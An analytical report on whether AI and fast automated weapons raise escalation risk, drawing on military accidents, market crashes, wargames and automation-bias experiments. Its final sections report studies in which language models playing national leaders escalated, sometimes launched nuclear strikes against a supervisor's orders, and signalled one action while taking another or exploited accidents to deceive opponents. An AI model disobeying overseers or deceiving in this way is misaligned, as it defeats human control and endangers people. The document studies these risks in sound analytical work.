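The risk of escalation may be greatest when powerful countries back opposite sides in a smaller war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this risk into four factors: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often the powers fail to defuse that pressure. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the risk. The speed of automated fighting mainly affects the last two factors.

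According to Kempkey and colleagues, no smaller war of this kind led to a war between great powers during the Cold War. They credit direct communication, shared recognition of nuclear red lines, decisions that could take hours, and the distance between great powers and the local forces they supported. Autonomous weapons and shorter decision times could weaken some of these protections. However, Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction in which AI would push each factor, not the size of the effect or the likelihood of a great-power war.

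Leaders do not always have to decide fast when the fighting is fast. If two swarms destroy each other in five seconds, the governments can still spend a day considering what to do. They face a short deadline only if by waiting they would lose something they could not recover, such as the ability to defend a city or retaliate after a nuclear strike.

Automation can also give leaders more time by detecting missiles sooner and processing sensor data faster. Satellites and other sensors already produce more data than analysts can easily handle, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that faster processing could reassure leaders that no surprise attack was under way. An enemy that knew its preparations would be visible would also have less reason to attempt a surprise attack. Scharre, despite his warnings about flash war, agrees that AI could give leaders more time in nuclear early warning.

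These benefits depend on the software being right and on people checking it. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* lists automation bias and faster decision-making as separate strategic risks, but they can occur together. A leader who gains five minutes but doesn't use them to question the computer's output is no better off.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

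Leaders may also have less reason to retaliate when a fast battle destroys only machines. A government that loses a drone can more easily do nothing, or destroy a drone in return, than one that loses a crewed aircraft and may have to explain dead or captured pilots to an angry public. This could keep a flash war small even if it destroyed a lot of equipment. Researchers have tested whether people react more mildly to the loss of a drone.

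But governments may also take more risks with machines. Altmann and Sauer expect machines to make using force politically easier, especially in democracies. A government might send a drone where it would never send a pilot, and its enemy might be quicker to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. If losing a drone were a fifth as likely to provoke retaliation as losing a crewed aircraft, but drones were lost ten times as often, retaliation would be twice as common.

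Automated weapons also would not necessarily destroy only each other. A series of retaliatory strikes could easily hit a crewed ship or an air base, and the government would then have to answer for the deaths.

### Fast losses and nuclear forces

A government might fear losing a conventional war before it could make a reasoned decision about using nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could lead it to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which gives field commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues add that it might automate more of the launch process, raise its alert level or plan to strike first. These measures make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also make a mistaken launch more likely. A government could take them before any drones fought, because it would be acting on what it expected the drones to do.

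Fast conventional fighting could also damage nuclear forces directly, especially if nuclear and conventional forces share radars, communications or headquarters. Horowitz and colleagues describe an autonomous weapon that mistakenly hits part of a regional command network connected to the nuclear one. An autonomous cyber tool could also stray into a sensitive military network before anyone noticed. Either accident, like a deliberate attack on a shared radar, could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

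Small drones could add to this fear even though they carry little explosive. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a swarm could attack exposed equipment such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. Even if the attacker had no hope of disarming its enemy, the possibility of such an attack would make two nuclear powers more suspicious of each other.

Destroying a country's nuclear forces would be much harder. An attacker that finds a mobile missile launcher still has to pass on its position and send a weapon, and the launcher can move in the meantime. Hunting a submarine can take hours or days, because the attacker has to detect it, identify it and track it until a weapon arrives. Small uncrewed vessels have short-range sensors and limited power, and they can send little data underwater. Instant decisions by software would barely shorten either task.

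The attacker would also have to find and destroy almost everything at about the same time. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and each attack were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 36 percent. A single surviving missile could destroy a city, so a government might not try even if it had good odds against each launcher.

Horowitz adds that nuclear-armed countries already plan for conventional defeat, often under severe time pressure, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Horowitz and colleagues point out that much of the technology in autonomous weapons comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly, so cheap autonomous weapons could help weaker countries defend themselves without relying so heavily on nuclear weapons. If the technology instead gave one side a large conventional advantage, the weaker side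 might rely on nuclear weapons more.

### Confidence, trust and missing evidence

Horowitz's 2026 article on nuclear stability returns to the argument of his 2019 paper that governments are more willing to tolerate risky automation when they doubt their second-strike forces (the weapons that could retaliate after a nuclear attack), even if those doubts are unjustified. North Korea or Pakistan might therefore be more tempted by automation than the United States, and Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may reflect its conventional weakness.

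The hype and the later trust gap he describes would each bring a different nuclear danger. Few real examples of attacks exist, so early-warning software would have to learn largely from simulated ones and might fail in ways that testing did not reveal. During the hype, leaders might believe the software's false alarms. They might also take more risks in a crisis because they overestimated how well their surveillance could track the enemy.

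While operators trust the software less than its performance warrants, they might ignore it when it could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz hopes that experience will eventually bring trust into line with performance, but he thinks slightly too little trust might be useful in missile warning because it would encourage operators to check the computer's output.

He acknowledges that no empirical evidence settles whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. Countries have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear forces, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

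Conventional drone forces, by contrast, fight every day, so their commanders can discover faults and adjust how much they trust the software. Drones and sometimes lives are lost in the process. But this experience comes mainly from drones that people control, or that attack targets unable to respond automatically, so armies can learn little from it about what would happen if two autonomous swarms fought each other.

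## Past cases of automated systems outrunning their supervisors

Automated air defences have helped to shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of those accidents almost second by second. Nobody has yet seen two autonomous swarms fight each other, but financial markets offer a different kind of evidence, because rival trading programs already react to each other in fractions of a second.

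### Patriot batteries and allied aircraft, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it has to distinguish missiles from friendly jets and airliners. Hawley, a psychologist who has studied Patriot for the Army since the late 1970s, thought the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it.

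Ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in every step of an engagement, so Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Army came away very confident in it. Yet GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US defence department account of the war, reports that batteries also fired 22 or 24 missiles at targets that did not exist. It found no such firings after 23 January, about a week into the fighting, presumably because engineers had fixed the equipment and software.

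On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery tracked it, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

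The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found many causes. Programmers had written the software's criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made the criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

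The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed their rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

After this, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, a battery operating this way shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot.

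Accounts differ on how U.S. missiles came to be fired at the Navy jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's summary of the inquiry, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Their reports seemed to confirm one another, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, radar interference had created a false missile track, and the officer at the command centre ordered the batteries only to ready their launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once.

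In the first version, people wrongly decided to fire. In the second, nobody meant to fire yet, and the safeguard added after the first accident helped cause the next one. Hawley's version deserves considerable weight because he led the Army's later study of human error in the two shootdowns and his team read inquiry documents that remain classified, but he published it 14 years after the event.

Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriots had successfully engaged eight of the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth too. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so this happened about once in every 20,000 sorties, but the two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. If Iraq had fired only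 one missile and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, two of its three engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

Automatic fire is safest when most objects in the sky are hostile, as they may be during a mass Shahed raid. On a quiet night with friendly aircraft flying, the same software would have few real targets but just as many chances to make a mistake.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the warnings never reached the people who trained its crews. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The general who commissioned Hawley's study asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators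 more control, but that only helps if they can make good decisions in that one minute.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the events.

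| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | Radar detects the airliner after take-off |
| 06:50 | 74 km | An operator picks up a military IFF code and reports an F-14 fighter; the ship is already sending radio warnings |
| 06:51 | 52 km | The captain tells his headquarters that he will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 37 km | The captain holds his fire; the airliner is climbing through 10,000 feet |
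| Late 06:53 | 28 to 22 km | A crewman begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | About 18 km | The captain orders the attack |
| 06:54 | 15 km | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The airliner climbed throughout the flight, stayed in its assigned corridor and sent a civilian code. Aegis recorded all of this correctly.

The military code probably came from a different aircraft that was on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran used for both civilian and military flights. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airport, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The radar worked, but the system's design contributed to the mistake.

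The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the crewman's console showed the aircraft climbing. Medical specialists suggested that stress and the belief that he was watching an attack had led him to reject information that did not fit that belief. The captain's air-defence adviser repeated the report without checking the screen in front of him. The large displays the captain was using did not show altitude in real time.

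US military leaders disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because the captain would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft heading for his ship as a possible attacker. Crowe also placed the main blame on Iran. The US military was investigating itself without the airliner's flight recorder, so its verdict on blame deserves more caution than its timeline, which rests on the tapes.

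The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he gave the order to fire, but he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Crist estimated that this left the captain less than a minute to decide. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about as long, and they trusted software that was wrong. The data on the Vincennes was accurate, but the officers believed colleagues who contradicted it. People approved both attacks, so requiring human approval would not have prevented either accident.

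*Machine Failing* (2024) groups the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns with other accidents caused in part by flaws in how militaries buy and develop software. It also covers the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems in the navigation software. This history gives some reason to be wary when a military blames an accident on operators alone.

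### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a Soviet satellite system, falsely reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people, and the country was already on alert for retaliation, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None*.

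Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later told interviewers that Oko had shown only five missiles, and that he doubted the United States would begin a nuclear war with so few. Ground radars detected no missiles. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, so much of the story depends on what Petrov remembered years later.

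Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is difficult to judge, because Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to decide within minutes whether to believe the warning and order an attack, and they might have shared his doubts.

Petrov could compare the alarm with his idea of what a real attack would look like, and he had a few minutes to see whether other sensors confirmed it. A Patriot crew that sees one missile approaching has less to go on, since a real attack on a radar might involve only one missile. Petrov's scepticism would have been disastrous if the attack had been real. The episode illustrates the value of a second, independent sensor, but it is not evidence that people reliably recognise false alarms.

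### Trading programs that outran their owners

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell more than 9 percent below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by US regulators, describes how a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about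 200 to their combined holdings.

The resales increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The program could not distinguish 100 trades in which 100 contracts found lasting buyers from 100 trades in which ten contracts each changed hands ten times. It therefore treated a shortage of real buyers as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, and each faster round of selling gave the other programs more contracts to resell to one another.

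The futures exchange's computers stopped this part of the crash at 2:45:28 pm by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, other buyers came in and the price began to recover. Individual share prices kept swinging for several minutes, and some shares traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, so the 2010 inquiry may have missed part of the cause.

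Knight Capital, a firm that handled share orders for brokers, lost money through a fault in its own software, without another program triggering it. Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, its engineers installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. A signal meant for the new code activated an abandoned program on that server, which kept sending orders because it could not register that it had already filled them. Knight made about four million trades in roughly 45 minutes while handling just 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm.

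Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was plenty of time to switch off a server, but they did not know which fault to fix. Their system had sent them 97 automated emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. When the engineers intervened, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there too and increased the losses.

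The system's speed made each minute of confusion expensive, but most of the delay came from working out what was wrong. An officer supervising a swarm could have the same difficulty. To stop the swarm safely, the officer would need to know whether it was attacking by mistake or defending itself against an attack that people had not yet noticed.

### How a market halts and why a war cannot

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. These did not halt trading during the flash crash of 2010 because the lowest threshold was then a fall of 10 percent, which the market did not reach. Under the rules adopted afterwards, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. Falls in March 2020 triggered the 7 percent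 halt four times.

A separate rule covers individual stocks. Computers calculate a permitted price range from the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. Traders can use the pause to check their programs and decide whether the new price makes sense.

A halt works because buyers and sellers trade through exchanges that follow the same rules. When an exchange stops matching orders, it does so for everyone at once, so no trader gains by carrying on. Exchanges can also cancel some trades made before a halt.

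A stock exchange can halt trading, but no comparable body can halt the weapons of two opposing armies. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it needs time to meet and vote, any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and it has no access to either side's software.

Two armies could agree in advance on when both would pause, but they would have trouble choosing a trigger. Everyone in a market sees the same index, whereas after a swarm battle each army would have its own estimate of who had fired, how often and at what. Even a sincere agreement could fail if one side counted the enemy's evasive manoeuvre as an attack and concluded that the threshold had been passed, while the other saw no reason to stop.

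### How far the cases resemble a flash war

In none of the military cases did two hostile automated systems escalate against each other. The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the airliner were not attacking the forces that fired at them, and the American missiles that Oko reported did not exist. The accidents are good evidence that software and people make fatal mistakes together when they have a minute or less to act, but we cannot infer from them how often one mistake would provoke automatic replies from an enemy.

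The nearest military example is a third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board mentions, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system. Patriot batteries also fired on friendly aircraft during the same campaign, but the batteries and aircraft belonged to one coalition, whose commanders could tell them to stop shooting at each other.

The flash crash is the only one of these cases in which automated systems clearly amplified each other. It also resembles Altmann and Sauer's imagined swarms, because trading firms keep their programs secret and cannot test them together beforehand. Programs that each follow a sensible rule can therefore produce a result none of their owners wanted.

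A battle between drones would spread more slowly than a market crash, because drones need time to reach their targets. But it could be harder to stop. Falling prices attract buyers, who profit by helping to end a crash, while heavy losses may lead an army to send more weapons.

Governments responded to the military accidents far more slowly than machines respond to each other. Despite the deaths and the fighting already under way, the destruction of Flight 655 did not start a larger war between Iran and the United States. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that accidents had often raised tensions between countries but had not led to escalation. In those cases, leaders could still choose how to respond after the shooting stopped.

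## Wargames and experiments on speed, machines and escalation

Researchers can use wargames to study how people would react to a fast fight between machines. These games and related experiments mostly test the last two steps in the argument from speed: that automated forces act too fast for people to intervene, and that the fighting then grows into a wider war. Some recent studies replace the human players with language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

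### RAND's game at machine speed

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, ran a wargame to find out whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says the machines escalated in ways that the human players did not expect and could not manage.

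RAND's full study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong's description also fits accidental escalation, because the players did not expect what the machines did. Either way, the result supports the third and fourth links.

RAND's findings offer only modest support because they come from one exploratory game. There was no matching game with slower machines, so the players might have escalated anyway. The game also involved no real swarms fighting each other. In a tabletop game, rules or umpires determine what the machines do, so the outcome depends partly on the designers' assumptions about them. A game like this can show that a fast, unwanted escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

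The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show how committed they were, a use that has little to do with speed. A government that lets its weapons fire without human approval has less control over what happens next, so an enemy may take its threats more seriously. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found experimental evidence of a similar effect for automated nuclear threats.

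This matters for the second link because it gives armies a reason to delegate besides speed, jamming and the shortage of operators. But the signal works only if the enemy can see it. If the setting is a checkbox in the software, as Altmann and Sauer suggest it may be, a government would need another way to prove that it had selected it.

RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. For example, a commander who pulls back some ships to ease tensions will fail if the enemy's software registers only that the ships have moved.

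The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Stanford's Hoover Institution later ran a game about a crisis in the South China Sea. In the scenario, an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines, and both the United States and China had sent many uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft. The experts who played it concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argued that the United States would give up little by doing so, since it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway.

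Similar caution about automatic return fire could help even if only one side adopted it. Suppose two armies take turns replying to each other's fire. Each shot by the cautious army draws an average of 1.5 automatic replies, while each shot by the other army draws an average of 0.5. Every full exchange then multiplies the number of shots by 0.75, so the firing eventually stops. The cautious army might lose more weapons in the meantime. Shugart's game compared possible rules but did not measure how often fast machines would cause escalation without them.

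### Losing a drone or losing a crew

How leaders respond to losses partly determines whether a local fight becomes a wider war. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis.

In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia fired a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams learned that the missile had destroyed a Predator drone. The other three learned that it had destroyed a crewed MC-12 and killed all four people on board. Lin-Greenberg assigned the teams at random and kept everything else the same.

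None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. An army officer on one of these teams said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

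Seven teams is a small sample, but a split this clean is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the probability that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

The teams that lost a crewed aircraft also lost four people, so their response might have been a reaction to the deaths alone. Lin-Greenberg checked this with a survey of 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. He varied whether a missile hit a drone or a crewed aircraft, and whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. On average, the officers wanted a tougher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

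The restraint had limits. Players worried that ignoring the loss of a drone would invite more attacks, and one team threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg expects a state's patience to run out if its drone losses mount, especially if its fleet is small. All his teams were planning for the American military, and they faced no opposing team that could exploit their caution.

In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. The total risk of escalation could therefore rise.

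### How both results can be true

RAND's players saw fast machines escalate a conflict, while Lin-Greenberg's players reacted mildly to the loss of a drone. These results are compatible because they concern different parts of a crisis. In Lin-Greenberg's game, a missile hit a remotely piloted Predator, and the team spent half an hour discussing how to respond. Nothing else happened during that time, and no weapon fired back automatically. RAND's players, by contrast, had trouble keeping up with what their machines were doing.

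Wong's team had speculated that robots in the RAND game might destroy each other without anybody caring. Instead, by her account, the fighting spread until it killed people, and "it was a different game after that". This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, in which players stayed calm only when the United States had lost nothing but a machine.

Speed could therefore make escalation more likely by allowing more engagements, any of which might kill someone. If each engagement has a 1 percent chance of causing a death, a chain of eight has about an 8 percent chance of killing at least one person, and a chain of 387 has a 98 percent chance. In the earlier example, where each engagement set off 1.5 more every ten seconds, chains averaged 387 engagements after two minutes. By the time people could intervene, a death would probably have removed the reason for restraint.

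The danger also depends on where the machines fight. Two groups of uncrewed boats could destroy each other on an empty stretch of sea without killing anyone, while a much shorter fight around a crewed carrier might kill people in its first minute.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest this is because an enemy should expect a strike in return for killing an American crew but may face only a diplomatic protest for destroying a drone.

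Wargames tend to encourage action because people who come to play want to do something. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists this bias alongside small numbers of games and the difficulty of controlling for players' backgrounds. Lin-Greenberg adds that low stakes and short timescales may make people take more risks than they would in a real crisis. The escalation in RAND's game is therefore less convincing. The restraint of the four drone teams is more impressive because they held back despite these pressures.

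A better test would repeat RAND's crisis scenario several times each with fast and slow machines, and vary whether the first clash killed anyone. When fast machines destroyed only other machines, players should escalate little further if speed mattered only because it led to deaths, but should still escalate if speed itself confused or frightened them.

### Whether people check the machine

A person supervising an automated weapon can stop an unwanted attack only if they notice that the software is wrong, so automation bias is important to the third link. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

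Participants first tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Abandoning a correct answer because an algorithm gives bad advice is automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

The effect of experience with AI was not linear. People with the least experience leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make operators trust it too much, so armies should check whether their training goes far enough to correct this.

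In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice.

This is encouraging for armies that rely on human supervisors, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military training may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn published their results from the public, so the cadets had also had longer to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. Only 45 percent of invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

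The cadets were also safe while they answered, unlike the Patriot crew that had about a minute to respond to what looked like a missile. An experiment that varied the time available from a few minutes to a few seconds would test more directly whether fast fighting makes human supervision ineffective.

Automated targeting may add to the problem by giving each person more to check. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using Maven, an American system that helps to find targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the twenty review the same number of targets, each person has about 100 times as many to check as a member of the 2003 cell did.

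Better software does not necessarily make people more careful either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who concluded that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The total number of unnoticed errors can still fall. If software is wrong 10 percent of the time and people catch half of its mistakes, 5 percent of its answers are unnoticed errors. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time and people catch only a tenth of its mistakes, the figure is 1.8 percent. A commander who judges supervisors by that figure might not notice that they have almost stopped checking.

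Teaching people to distrust machines would not solve this. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct information from their computers. A supervisor has to be willing to overrule the machine when it is wrong and otherwise accept its output, often without knowing whether it is right.

### Language models as national leaders

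Experiments with language models mainly concern the fourth link, because the models take the place of leaders deciding how to respond to a crisis. These experiments are poor evidence about the first three links. A language model playing a president reads a description of a crisis and writes about a rival's reputation before choosing a policy, which a drone's guidance software does not do. The model's choices could matter if governments used such models as advisers, but they do not show how two swarms would react to each other.

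An influential early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all of which are now long out of date. In each simulation, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 days and chose each country's moves from 27 options, including peace talks and nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and was the only model whose developers had not used human feedback to train it towards preferred behaviour.

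Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models produced some. Escalation could also be sudden and hard to predict. That would be a serious problem if a government used a model as an adviser, because it could consult the model for months without seeing its worst advice.

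Later researchers found similar behaviour in newer models. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. Jensen and colleagues gave seven models questions about 400 international situations and found that some models escalated much more than others. The models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. A result from one model playing one country may therefore not apply to other models or countries.

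*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison for the argument from speed. The study compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an American AI weapon set to fire automatically misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Payne, summarising the study, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and strongly affected by changes in the scenario. The models' response to a machine's mistake is therefore a poor guide to what human leaders would do.

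### How GPT-5.2 behaved before a deadline

Payne, of King's College London, simulated 21 nuclear crises between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The models acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

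Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, although they ended after 40 turns if nobody had won. The other twelve had a deadline after which the current result would become final. GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline than in games without one.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of the highest level it reached | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning) |
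| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17 percent | 100 percent |

In a wargame in which its government's survival was at stake, GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for threatening more than it carried out. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear escalation but conducted only conventional operations. On turn 19, the last, it ordered an expanded nuclear campaign. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, on the assumption that GPT-5.2 would not risk crossing the nuclear threshold.

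The rules then turned that order into full nuclear war. Payne had given every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe by accident. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. Payne says accidents caused both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, though some of his footnotes describe them as deliberate choices. He says only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war.

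Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, but this follows from the rules. Each nuclear-level action had a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, so 20 such actions would cause at least one 88 percent of the time. The models' responses to accidents are more informative. The models sometimes tried to exploit an accident by letting the opponent believe they had become reckless, and that kind of misunderstanding could turn a malfunction into a wider conflict.

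GPT-5.2 was restrained before deadlines approached, but neither it nor the other models ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the next move.

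The rules help to explain this. In each turn, the side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that held back was likely to lose. Nuclear combat destroyed much of both sides' forces, but the models had no real cities or citizens to protect. A human leader who used nuclear weapons to gain a few points of territory would have much more to lose.

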